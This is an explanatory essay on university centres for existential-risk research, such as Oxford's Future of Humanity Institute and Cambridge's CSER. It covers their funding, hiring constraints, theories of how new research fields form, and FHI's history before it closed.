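# University centres and organisational capacity in existential-risk research

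## Existential-risk research and its university centres

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects, and of ways to prevent them. Its subjects include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Scientists have warned about some of these dangers since the first atomic bombs were built, but the attempt to study them together, as one class of risk with its own concepts and methods, dates from the early 2000s. Much of this work has taken place in a few small university research centres. The first of these, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), opened at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) followed at Cambridge, and related centres later opened at Berkeley, Georgetown and Chicago.

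### What counts as an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), coined the term in a 2002 paper. Under this definition, a collapse from which civilisation never recovered would be an existential catastrophe even if millions of people survived. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to humanity on a global scale, from which recovery may be possible. Most writers treat existential risks as the extreme end of this wider class.

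Researchers disagree about how severe a catastrophe must be to count as a global catastrophic risk. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review by Sundaram and Mani (2025) for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, compares the proposed thresholds. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation proposed the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, and Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 for a quarter, along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. The 1918 influenza meets the first threshold but not the second. On the highest estimate it killed 100 million people, which is ten times Bostrom and Ćirković's figure but about 5.4% of the people then alive.

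Sundaram and Mani adopt 10% but call the number arbitrary. Their working definition of existential risk is also narrower than Bostrom's. It covers extinction and the irreversible collapse of society worldwide, but not a stable future that falls permanently short of what humanity could have achieved.

### A subject without a department

Shahar Avin and colleagues, whose 2018 scheme Sundaram and Mani describe, trace an asteroid strike's route to global catastrophe through three steps: nobody has the technology to stop the asteroid, dust from the impact spreads over a large area, and the dust blocks the light that food production depends on. An astronomer can address the first step, an atmospheric scientist the second, and an agronomist or economist the third, but none of them has much professional reason to study all three. S. M. Amadae, CSER's director, points out in Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary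 teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) that volcanic eruptions, climate change and nuclear winter can all cause food shortages, so a measure against one may help against the others.

A lack of evidence is a further obstacle. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh observe in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* that these events are very rare or have never happened, so researchers have little data and few past cases to learn from. They cannot test a model of human extinction the way an epidemiologist can test a model of influenza against previous winters. They rely on horizon-scanning (structured searches for emerging threats), scenarios and pooled expert judgement, methods that do not belong to any single department. The field also raises questions for moral philosophers, such as how much worse it would be to lose everyone than to lose nearly everyone, and much of its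 early work was philosophy.

Volcanologists, epidemiologists and arms-control specialists already have departments, and a sceptic could argue that each risk should stay with the people who know it. Most centres do work on a single risk, according to Physics Today, and Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh call the established research communities a vital resource. The case for a separate field rests on problems that no single community covers, chiefly the interactions among hazards. Daniel Holz, the physicist who founded the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago, told Physics Today that the risks of AI are generally risks of AI plus something else, such as nuclear command or cyberattacks. That is a good argument for collaboration, but it is less clear that it calls for a new discipline, which Holz gives as his ultimate goal.

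Having no home discipline also affects careers. Sundaram and Mani found few if any journals for the field, and they report anecdotally that much of its output consists of reports, forum posts and informally circulated documents. Although the scholarly literature has grown quickly since about 2010, a philosophy faculty hiring a lecturer looks for publications in philosophy journals, and a candidate whose best work is a report on feeding people after a nuclear war has no obvious faculty to apply to.

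### The main centres

Existential-risk research has usually been organised in university centres, which are research units built around a problem. A centre usually depends on grants and on a host department, the faculty or department that employs its staff and approves its hiring, grants and spending.

The number of such centres depends on who is counting. Sundaram and Mani list four university institutes that exist mainly to study existential and global catastrophic risk: CSER, FHI (already closed when they wrote), a graduate school at Kyoto and a centre at Peking University. They list fourteen more for which existential risk is one focus among others. The boundaries of these lists are unclear. The longer one includes MIT's programme on the science and policy of global change, but neither includes the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which published many papers on existential risk.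 Sundaram and Mani also write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, which is hard to reconcile with their own entries for Kyoto and Peking. Both work at CSER, so their account comes from within one of the centres they list.

Of the seven centres in the table below, FHI and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) have closed. GPI worked in philosophy, economics and psychology on how to do the most good. The other five centres were active in 2026. In September, Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity still listed CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI, as research centres. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (2026), or CHAI, which works on the technical foundations of safe AI, invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) supplies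 policymakers with research on technology and security. In April it reported that Helen Toner had been its interim executive director, and in August it was publicising its researchers' articles.

Private donors and foundations provided most of the centres' initial funding. CSER says its seed funding came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, provided launch funding for two of the American centres. It gave $5,555,550 to CHAI (Open Philanthropy, *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016) and ten times as much to CSET (Open Philanthropy, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, 2019). CSER's *About us* describes the Leverhulme Centre as a ten-year, £10 million project.

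| Centre | University and host | Founded | Main early funder | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | 2005 | Not named in the institute's own history | Closed 16 April 2024 |
| CSER | Cambridge, Institute for Technology and Humanity (since 2023) | 2012 | Jaan Tallinn | Active |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | University of California, Berkeley | 2016 | Open Philanthropy ($5.6 million over five years) | Active |
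| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge, Institute for Technology and Humanity (since 2023) | 2016 | Leverhulme Trust (£10 million over ten years) | Active |
| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford | 2018 | Not named in the institute's own history | Closed end of July 2025 |
| CSET | Georgetown, Walsh School of Foreign Service | 2019 | Open Philanthropy ($55 million over five years) | Active |
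| Existential Risk Laboratory | Chicago | By 2022 | Early funder unclear; Physics Today names the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, as one funder | Active |

Sources can differ on when a centre was founded. Sundaram and Mani, who work at CSER, date its founding to 2011, a year earlier than the centre itself does. Physics Today's June 2026 account of the field mentions no centre founded in 2025 or 2026. It does report that CSER began a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience in 2025, with about 30 students from 14 countries. CSER plans to admit its first PhD students in autumn 2027.

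### Who employs the staff, and for how long

A university department has permanent academic staff, a recurring income (from tuition fees, public funds or endowment) and the authority to appoint people and teach for degrees. A centre often has none of these. Its researchers sign contracts with the university, usually through the host department, and its director needs that department's approval to open a post or submit a grant application. The director therefore has to find the money and the right candidate, and also persuade a committee whose members have their own posts to fill. By withholding approval, a host can stop a centre that has willing funders. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) before the institute closed.

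Overheads often cause friction. A research grant pays direct costs such as salaries and travel. The university also has to heat the building, run the payroll and check the contracts, and it recovers those costs by adding a percentage, the overhead, to the grant. Private foundations often pay a lower rate than government agencies do. If a project has direct costs of £1 million and the university estimates its overhead at 50%, a funder that pays in full sends £1.5 million, while one that caps overheads at 10% sends £1.1 million. The university must then find the remaining £400,000 elsewhere or reduce those services, so a centre that wins more grants on these terms can leave its host with a larger shortfall.

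Most grants run for a few years, and the posts they fund usually end with them. Researchers on these fixed-term contracts know the end date from the start and, in a three-year post, may spend much of the third year applying for other jobs. A centre with several grants has several end dates to manage. CSER's *Fundraising Success* lists at least eight grant-makers and donors. Having that many funders makes the centre less dependent on any one of them, but it also means more applications and reports to write.

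A five-year grant is hard to use for permanent posts, because a permanent post commits the university to a salary for perhaps thirty years. The university would have to pay for the remaining years, so it normally agrees only if it expects a lasting income to cover them. A donor can provide that income through an endowment, whose yearly return pays the salary, but this is expensive. Endowing a post that costs $150,000 a year takes $3.75 million if the endowment pays out 4% a year. Open Philanthropy's grant to CHAI could have endowed one such post, with some money left over, or employed seven such researchers for five years. A funder that wants research done quickly will choose the seven, and the centre will then have to find money for their salaries again in year six.

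CHAI's senior people did not depend on its grant for their jobs, because its leader, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and his co-investigators already held professorships at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. Open Philanthropy still expected long-term support to make recruitment easier for Russell, and understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new money. Greater scale also helps, though the funding still has an end date. CSET had grown to more than 50 full-time staff when Open Philanthropy, its main funder, added $42 million, bringing the centre's total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million.

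### Capacity, credibility and convening power

Organisational capacity is the ability to turn money and ideas into research through hiring, supervision, management, administration and space. A centre can exist for years without much of it. CSER dates its founding to 2012, but in April 2015 the science writer Hebden (2015) still described it in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* as "a meeting of minds", with no physical home and a research programme in preparation. The centre had distinguished founders, including Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, but its first postdoctoral researchers did not arrive until that September.

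University centres had credibility, meaning that outsiders (other academics, officials, funders) were ready to treat their work as serious scholarship. New fields are short of this, and human extinction can easily sound like science fiction. One remedy is to draw on the reputation of an established institution. CSER's founders said openly that they wanted to steer a small fraction of Cambridge's intellectual resources, and "of the reputation built on its past and present scientific pre-eminence", towards humanity's survival, and CSER still quotes their words. Open Philanthropy similarly hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university, Berkeley, would secure the place of safety work within mainstream AI research.

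Convening power is the ability to get people from different disciplines and institutions to meet and work on a question. It depends on credibility, since busy people accept invitations from places they respect, and organising the meetings uses up capacity. The centres readily advertise their convening power, with CSER claiming more than thirty workshops and GPI twenty. These are the centres' own counts, and they don't show whether anyone who attended did different work afterwards.

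Field-building means deliberately creating a research field by funding, training, convening, setting agendas and founding organisations. GPI published research agendas and ran a programme for economists who had not yet begun a doctorate. According to Holz, XLab's ten-week summer fellowship has taken more than 100 students since 2022. Funders build fields too. Open Philanthropy justified the CHAI grant as field-building, and said its impression, from an investigation still in progress at the time, was that new academic centres are a very common part of successful philanthropic efforts to build fields. That impression is weaker support than it sounds, because if most failed efforts also founded centres, it would not help a funder decide whether to found one.

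### The counterfactual problem

A counterfactual is what would have happened without the centre, grant or programme in question. Suppose a student spends a summer as a fellow at one of these centres and three years later takes a job in pandemic preparedness. The centre will count her as a success. But she applied because the subject already interested her, and the centre picked her because she was good, so she might well have taken the same job anyway. To measure the fellowship's effect, one would need to know what similar applicants who did not get a place went on to do. If six in ten fellows enter the field and five in ten of the similar applicants do too, the fellowship led roughly one fellow in ten to enter the field.

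It is also hard to know how much a centre contributed to an idea. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) counts existential risk among the ideas it helped to germinate, but its list of key papers marks Bostrom's 2002 article as predating the institute. The concept arose without a centre. It may have needed one to attract other researchers, but nobody can directly observe what those researchers would have done without FHI.

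Open Philanthropy hoped that CHAI would lead more researchers to work on AI safety "than otherwise would have". Alongside the grant, it recorded a forecast about outcomes that were easier to check. It gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. A centre could pass both of these tests of capacity and credibility while employing only people who would have worked on AI safety anyway.

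## Theories of how new research fields form and what limits them

Scholars who start a new field must spend time on questions that their own disciplines may not reward. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, tried to explain when groups of scholars do this and when they succeed. The two sociologists drew on research on social movements, asking what organisation and resources a group of academics could command and how it framed its appeals. Walder (2009) recounts that earlier theories had traced social movements to frustration or class conflict, and that later researchers turned first to organisation and resources, then to framing.

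### When scholars form a movement

Frickel and Gross define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme "in the face of resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community". Existential-risk research has a programme and some organisation, but it is harder to establish that it faces resistance. A public-health researcher may see human extinction as an extreme case within ordinary risk studies, in which case there is no orthodoxy to overturn. But Currie's *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* borrows an idea from Huw Price, one of CSER's founders, that some subjects are a "reputation trap", where a respected scientist can lose their good name merely by considering the subject with an open mind. That is some evidence of resistance, though it comes from people inside the movement.

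According to the theory's first proposition, a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the main intellectual tendencies of the day. Departing from the mainstream is less risky for an eminent professor than for a postdoctoral researcher. CSER fits this well, since its founders included Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal. FHI is a less obvious fit. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk predates Rees's 2003 book *Our Final Century?*, which Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh place at the start of research on these risks as a class, so the idea may have come before the complaints of eminent scholars.

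The longer history fits the proposition less well, because eminent physicists had been warning about nuclear war for half a century before the field formed. This suggests that something else determined the timing, though it doesn't refute Frickel and Gross, who claim only that complaints make a movement more likely. It may also matter that the physicists mostly objected to what governments did, whereas the proposition concerns complaints about how other scholars work.

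The article's second proposition is that movements do better when conditions give them access to money, jobs, equipment, data and prestige. A reader's notes on the article, *R5* (2023), also record the claim that a movement's members eventually need secure academic posts if it is to succeed. Most posts at the existential-risk centres end with the grant that pays for them, so if the claim is right, one would expect a burst of activity followed by trouble keeping staff.

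Currie's career shows how hard it can be to tell whether the field gains or loses when a researcher leaves a centre. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported his work as a research associate, according to CSER's *Adrian Currie*, and he then became a lecturer in Exeter's department of sociology, philosophy and anthropology. The move could be a loss, because a centre no longer employs him to work on existential risk, or a gain, because the field now has a sympathetic lecturer in an ordinary department. Which it is depends on what he works on there. CSER describes his main interest as how scientists produce knowledge when evidence is thin, which covers palaeontology as well as human extinction.

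The proposition also risks being circular. If a field counts as successful when it has posts and money, we learn little from finding that posts and money lead to success. A fair test would measure a movement's resources early on and its standing ten or twenty years later. If poorly resourced movements did as well as rich ones, that would count against the proposition.

Frickel and Gross's third proposition is that a movement is more likely to succeed when it has more local places to recruit. Their examples, listed in the philosopher Daniel Little's blog post *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (Understanding Society, 2014), are laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, describes these as places where members can have "sustained contact with potential recruits". A doctoral programme allows years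 of contact, compared with a day or two at a workshop. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh record that by about 2018 Copenhagen, Gothenburg, Warwick and Harvard had courses or workshops covering existential risk. CSER, however, will have no PhD students of its own before 2027, so until then it has to recruit researchers trained elsewhere.

The proposition would look weak for existential-risk research if most researchers had decided to enter the field before they met anyone from a centre, for instance after reading a book or a website. It would look stronger if universities with a centre produced more existential-risk researchers than similar universities without one. However, the measured effects of centres and meetings come from other fields.

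The fourth proposition is that a movement's success depends on framing, or whether its members present their ideas in ways that resonate with the concerns of people already working in a field. Currie, for example, suggests treating existential risk as a "crisis discipline", an idea the biologist Michael Soulé developed in 1985 by comparing conservation biology with cancer research. Researchers in a crisis discipline bring together whatever expertise serves a practical goal, and they may have to give advice before the theory is complete. An ecologist would find that description familiar. A donor might respond better to the number of lives at stake, and one presentation may not suit both.

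Officials have shown some interest in existential risk. The British government's chief scientific adviser included a chapter on it in his 2014 annual report, and the Finnish government sponsored a report on it in 2017. But Frickel and Gross's proposition about framing concerns scholars, who referee the papers and appoint the lecturers, and some were unconvinced by the framing. Aicardi and colleagues, writing about the Human Brain Project in the special issue that Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh introduced, complained in 2018 that speculation about general AI was premature and diverted attention from more pressing problems. A framing's resonance is easiest to see after a movement has succeeded, so a proper test would present the same research to academics under several framings and compare their responses. Finding no difference would count against the proposition.

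Little objects to the name "general theory" because he thinks Frickel and Gross generalise about the conditions that help or hinder movements but leave out how particular institutions and networks worked in particular cases. Frickel himself made modest claims for the theory when Muehlhauser interviewed him. Muehlhauser then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, so he was asking partly as a possible user of the theory. Frickel replied that the theory, seen as a recipe, was "still under development". He added that case studies, which make up much of the evidence, are not designed to produce general knowledge, and that he wanted explicit comparisons across disciplines and countries. The four propositions are more useful to someone running a centre as a checklist than for making predictions.

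### Borrowed credibility

Frickel told Muehlhauser that many scientists are largely mistaken in believing that the best new ideas drive science. He thinks new ideas are necessary, but that the ones that succeed have champions who build networks and alliances. One way to start building these is to borrow an established reputation, as CSER's founders set out to do.

The sociologist Robert Merton called one part of this process the Matthew effect, after a verse in Matthew's Gospel about giving more to those who already have. *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* describes how eminent scientists get disproportionate credit while unknown ones get too little for comparable work. In his original 1968 article, *The Matthew Effect in Science*, Merton also wrote that a known name can make a contribution more visible. According to FORRT's glossary entry *Matthew effect (in science)*, young researchers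 can benefit too if they hold a prestigious fellowship.

Merton's most concrete case is a pair of papers by the biologists Richard Lewontin and Jack Hubby. They did the work together, published the papers back to back in the same journal, and took turns as first author. Other scientists cited the paper with Lewontin's name first about 525 times and the one with Hubby's name first about 310 times. Both men attributed the gap to Lewontin's greater fame among the population geneticists who read their work. That may be right, but Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results, which may have interested more people. Much of Merton's other evidence comes from interviews with Nobel laureates. They had little reason to exaggerate the effect, since it was less flattering to them than their prizes were, but they could only report their impressions.

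Merton applies the idea of cumulative advantage to organisations as well as individuals. A centre with Cambridge's name gets attention, which attracts applicants and donors. Better staff and more money then help it do work that attracts further attention. Its lead over rivals grows until some opposing process checks it. That process can be strong, as FHI closed despite having the longest head start of any centre.

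Getting a hearing helps a new field little if the audience does not regard its work as science. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists persuade the public that their work is science and that a rival's is not. He called this boundary-work and stressed that jobs and money depend on it. The National Science Foundation, for example, funds some physicists but does not fund psychics. Gieryn also discussed John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when paid posts for scientists were scarce, and who distinguished science from both religion and practical engineering. Gieryn concluded that science has no single fixed description. Scientists present it as empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, depending on which description best separates them from their current competitor.

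Researchers on human extinction compete with prophecy and popular alarm, and publishing in peer-reviewed journals is a standard way to distinguish their work from both. Peer review is most convincing when the referees are independent. In a very small field, the few people qualified to judge a paper on the ethics of extinction may well be the author's former colleagues, which gives outsiders less reason to be impressed by their approval.

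Outsiders can infer from a university's name that a committee examined an appointment, but this is informative only if the committee could have refused. If a centre could hire anyone it liked under Oxford's name, the name would gradually become less informative. The host department's approval of posts is therefore part of the benefit of being in a university, even though the centre's director will experience it mainly as delay.

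Famous founders can attract attention before a centre has published anything. Their fame is less helpful to the junior staff, who need reputations of their own to get permanent jobs. Merton tells of the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who thought his student S. K. Roy deserved about 95% of the credit for experiments on improving rice. Roy had no doctorate, and Haldane expected people to conclude that "either the research is no good, or I did it". A postdoctoral researcher who writes a report with Martin Rees may have a similar problem. Eminent founders also risk their own reputations when they back a subject that colleagues think foolish, which Price calls a reputation trap.

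None of this shows how much credibility the existential-risk centres have gained from their universities. One could test this by giving officials the same report with and without a university's name on the cover. If they rated the two versions as equally credible, the name would have added very little.

### Currie on cautious science

Peer review also has a drawback, if Currie is right. Most people asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 say 9, but 11 would also be correct if the rule were 1 followed by the odd primes. Currie calls a search cold when it stays close to the answers the searcher already expects, and hot when it jumps to distant ones. He defines a person's creativity as proportional to how likely they are to try a distant answer, and a community's as proportional to how likely its members are to explore a wide range of answers between them.

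Currie, partly following the philosopher Kyle Stanford, argues that academic incentives favour cold searches. Scientists depend on their peers for approval, and since the Second World War they have also had to compete for grants by sending proposals to reviewers, who like clear goals and likely results. The head of a large laboratory who pursues an unorthodox idea risks the careers of everyone who works there. Young researchers have good reason to choose topics that hiring committees already respect, because jobs are scarce. Currie cites a 2017 *Nature* editorial which estimated that three or four in every hundred British PhD students would get a permanent university post.

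Currie argues that existential risks call for a different approach. Researchers have few past cases to study, and many of the risks involve what he calls wild systems, in which the parts affect one another and outside shocks keep interfering. For example, an extreme solar flare could knock out all satellites, and nobody can work out the consequences for trade, medicine and politics by studying each separately. Researchers also don't know which dangers are missing from their lists.

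Currie calls a scientific community "well-adapted" when its incentives promote the results people want from it, given the evidence and methods available. He distinguishes this from the philosopher Philip Kitcher's idea of well-ordered science, which is about choosing the right questions at an acceptable cost. A government could rightly decide to fund research on existential risk and still get little from it, because the researchers it paid would go on choosing safe projects to protect their careers. Currie argues that science is badly adapted to existential risk because its incentives reward cold searches when the subject needs hot ones.

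The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Currie acknowledges that it is very general and has exceptions, calls his list of causes speculative, and leaves remedies to later work. He was also employed at CSER to study this question, so he was arguing for reforms that would favour his own kind of research. In *Creativity in the social epistemology of science* (2020), Schneider uses remarks by the physicist Carlo Rovelli to question how widely the account applies, and concludes that the relationship between creativity, conservatism and healthy inquiry is not yet well understood.

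There is a good case for peer review in this field because events are unlikely to correct a bad estimate of extinction risk in time to help, which leaves criticism from other experts as one of the few checks. Currie expects the field to get many things wrong, especially early on, and he worries that officials might act rashly on a mistake or lose faith after several. Both worries are reasons for more checking before publication. He concedes that his definition does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one, and that hot searches may add nothing to a community's knowledge if its members lose track of what others have tried. Journals keep a record that later researchers can find, while the field's informally circulated documents are much easier to lose.

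Currie's main example of a science becoming more creative also supports peer review. In 2017 Baron and colleagues challenged a division of the dinosaurs into two main groups that palaeontologists had accepted for more than a century. *Nature* published the challenge, so referees must have approved it. Referees evidently can accept an idea far from the accepted view when it comes with a large reanalysis of the data, though one case can't show that they are usually open-minded.

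Much of Currie's complaint concerns the review of grant proposals, which happens before anyone has done the work. This part is the most convincing, but it applies less to existential-risk centres than to most of science, because their private donors can skip academic review. His complaint about centralised funding may apply to them more, because a centre with a single dominant donor has few other funders to approach, whereas a physicist whose proposal fails at one agency can try another. Reviewing finished papers need not discourage unusual topics as much. Currie mentions the journal *PLOS ONE*, which publishes any result that its reviewers consider methodologically sound.

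A community can be creative without creative members. Currie points out that cautious people who start from very different assumptions can explore a wide range of ideas between them. A centre could hire a volcanologist, a lawyer and a philosopher who each published careful papers in their own discipline's journals, and still explore widely. Getting them to work together is the hard part. In CRASSH's *Meet the researcher Adrian Currie*, an interview given as he was leaving CSER, Currie said that real engagement across disciplines is often extremely difficult, but that there is plenty of space for it with the right organisation and people.

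### Capacity as a bottleneck

Hiring researchers takes time, even for a centre that already has funding. Frickel and Gross count money as a key resource, but a centre can't do research with it until it has hired someone. For example, if a donor gave a centre £10 million to spend over five years and each researcher cost £100,000 a year, the grant could pay for 100 researcher-years. The centre could employ 20 people for the full five years if it hired them all at the start.

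Now suppose the host department can manage only three hires a year, all on three-year contracts. The centre has three researchers in the first year, six in the second and nine in the third. From the fourth year on, three people leave each year as three arrive, so the headcount stays at nine. That makes 36 researcher-years, which cost £3.6 million and leave £6.4 million unspent. The table compares this with longer contracts and faster hiring.

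| Invented example | Headcount in years 1 to 5 | Researcher-years | Unspent after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hires a year, three-year contracts | 3, 6, 9, 9, 9 | 36 | £6.4m |
| 3 hires a year, five-year contracts | 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 | 45 | £5.5m |
| 6 hires a year, three-year contracts | 6, 12, 18, 18, 18 | 72 | £2.8m |
| 6 hires a year, five-year contracts | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 90 | £1.0m |

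Longer contracts add nine researcher-years, because nobody leaves before the grant ends. Doubling the hiring rate adds 36. With three-year contracts, each extra hire per year adds 12 researcher-years over the five years, so the host would need to make between eight and nine hires a year to spend the whole grant. A second £10 million would buy no additional research while the host was limited to three hires a year. Capacity is a bottleneck in this sense, as it was at FHI, which had a grant it could not fully spend.

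The contracts also run past the end of the grant. At three hires a year on five-year contracts, the centre would still owe 30 researcher-years of salary, or £3 million, after year five. The unspent money would cover this, but only if the donor agreed to an extension. Without an extension, the host could offer five-year contracts only to people it hired in the first year.

The model leaves out supervision. If the centre had two senior researchers who could each supervise four people, the headcount could never go above eight. Three hires a year would then give 33 researcher-years and six would give only 38, so faster hiring would help little without another supervisor. Supervisors are usually the hardest people to find, because a young field has had little time to train them.

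The model also treats all researchers as equally good. A host that doubled its hiring by accepting weaker candidates would gain the extra researcher-years in the model, but in practice some of the new staff might take up more of their supervisors' time than their work was worth. Finally, the model assumes that everyone stays to the end of their contract. If they all left after two years, the headcount in the original example would never rise above six, and the centre would get 27 researcher-years from a grant that could have paid for 100.

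## Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2024

In its first decade, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did not have enough money to fund all its research ideas, but it later had millions of pounds that it could not use to hire staff. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's final report, gives the fullest record of this change.

Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, calls the report an oral history and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The institute published the report itself (Future of Humanity Institute, 2024) and deposited it in Oxford's online repository on 12 April 2024, four days before closing.

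Sandberg's report is good evidence of what FHI's researchers were trying to do and what got in their way. It is most believable where he admits FHI's own failings, such as neglecting its relations with the university. It is much weaker on why the Faculty of Philosophy, FHI's host department, acted as it did, because it includes no account from anyone in the faculty. Its account of the final years also omits the university's 2023 suspension of Bostrom, FHI's director.

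The journalist Tom Ough filled some of these gaps in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) by interviewing former staff and reading a resignation letter. The faculty's chair declined an interview, and the university sent him a prepared statement. His article contains plenty of criticism of FHI, mostly from people who had worked there.

### Short of money

James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of the gift paid for FHI's first three years. The institute could afford only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, another new Oxford centre, shared an office building with FHI and protected it in its early years.

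Sandberg says the staff sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to bring in funding. The European Union funded FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008 and examined the ethics of improving human abilities. The researchers wrote the reports the grant required and tried to keep some time for questions that interested them more. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI counted 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg concedes that some of this work may have served the grants more than the institute's aims.

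The host department already had some influence over who joined FHI. Academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, so candidates needed a record that other academics would recognise. But FHI had money for only three researchers, so the number of appointments the faculty could process in a year hardly mattered.

Sandberg divides FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 into 60% from the Martin School (the Oxford body set up with Martin's gift), 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. He gives these amounts:

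| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, initial grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m |
| Private donor, supplement to that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, research on systemic risk | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 |

These sums come to about £4.4 million, or roughly £400,000 a year. The three shares add up to 100% without the European grant that funded ENHANCE or the $1.8 million that FHI researchers received from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, so they probably describe the institute's core funding and leave out some project grants.

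Amlin, for example, influenced FHI's choice of topic through its funding. Insurers rely on a few shared mathematical models of catastrophes, and the company wanted to know whether an error in those models could hurt the whole industry at once. FHI studied the problem and helped produce a scoring system for such risk in 2015. Sandberg thinks the work was useful but not a natural fit for FHI, and another Oxford institute later took it over.

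### The 2008 conference

In 2008 FHI held a conference and workshops on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published an edited book on the subject. Sandberg regards the conference as a milestone in building an academic community. Artificial intelligence was one of several topics, and the speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent theorist of the dangers of AI. At a workshop, participants estimated the risks in a survey. James Martin, FHI's main donor, also attended.

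The event shows that FHI had some ability to bring people together within three years of opening, when it was still very small. The conference's effect is harder to judge, since many of the speakers were presumably already interested in catastrophic risks and some would have met elsewhere.

FHI's 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a human mind onto a computer, led to a technical roadmap in 2008. Many of the original participants returned for a follow-up in Oxford in 2023, but Sandberg still describes the field as small and specialised.

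### How FHI chose its work

Bostrom wanted FHI to pick questions that researchers could make progress on and whose answers would most help humanity handle its future. He tried to spare his staff ordinary academic duties. They did not have to teach, and as funding improved they felt less pressure to publish in conventional ways. The institute held very few planning meetings, and researchers spent much of their time arguing in front of whiteboards.

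Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse. Its researchers looked for a neglected topic, tried to show that progress was possible, attracted others to it and then moved on. Work on AI followed the early part of this pattern. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general, but its chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). A study group discussed the drafts and wrote related papers, and FHI circulated an early manuscript at its first AI conference in January 2011. FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

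It is easier to credit FHI with the papers and appointments around *Superintelligence* than with the book's central idea. Bostrom's first papers on existential risk predate FHI, and he could perhaps have written the book in an ordinary philosophy post, though he would have had to teach and find his own study group. Sandberg concedes that on many topics FHI was not the only early actor, and that outside associates often did most of the field-building.

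### More money than the institute could use

FHI's income rose substantially after *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. The European Research Council awarded it €2 million, and Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and promised up to £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 award was about three times the total funding in the table above. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), it was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy.

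The institute grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. It hired more people when more money arrived, which is good evidence that money had been the main limit earlier. But much of the 2018 award remained unspent, which Sandberg blames on the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and, later, its hiring freezes.

He does not say how much was left, and some of it may never have reached Oxford. Open Philanthropy described the award as "up to" £13,428,434 over three years. It had committed $12,250,810, roughly 70% of the total at the exchange rates of the time, and the rest depended on successful hiring. Sandberg calls the funding unrestricted, but Good Ventures, the foundation that funded the award with Open Philanthropy, listed the grant's main purposes as recruiting for a training programme and keeping and attracting staff in biosecurity and AI governance. The money was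 largely for appointments, which FHI could not make without the faculty.

One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit, the "Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. At five minutes an email, that would be nearly 26 hours of work. We can't infer from one memorable grant how much work a typical one required, or how many of the emails were the faculty's fault. A similar count from another centre in the same faculty would make the number more informative.

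Senior appointments were even harder to make, and Sandberg says they were nearly impossible for anybody whose home discipline was not philosophy. Yet by this time most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers, and a team working on biological risks needs senior people who know biology. The difficulty therefore limited supervision as well as the number of staff. FHI was also short of space, and Sandberg remembers staff cramming desks into every conceivable corner.

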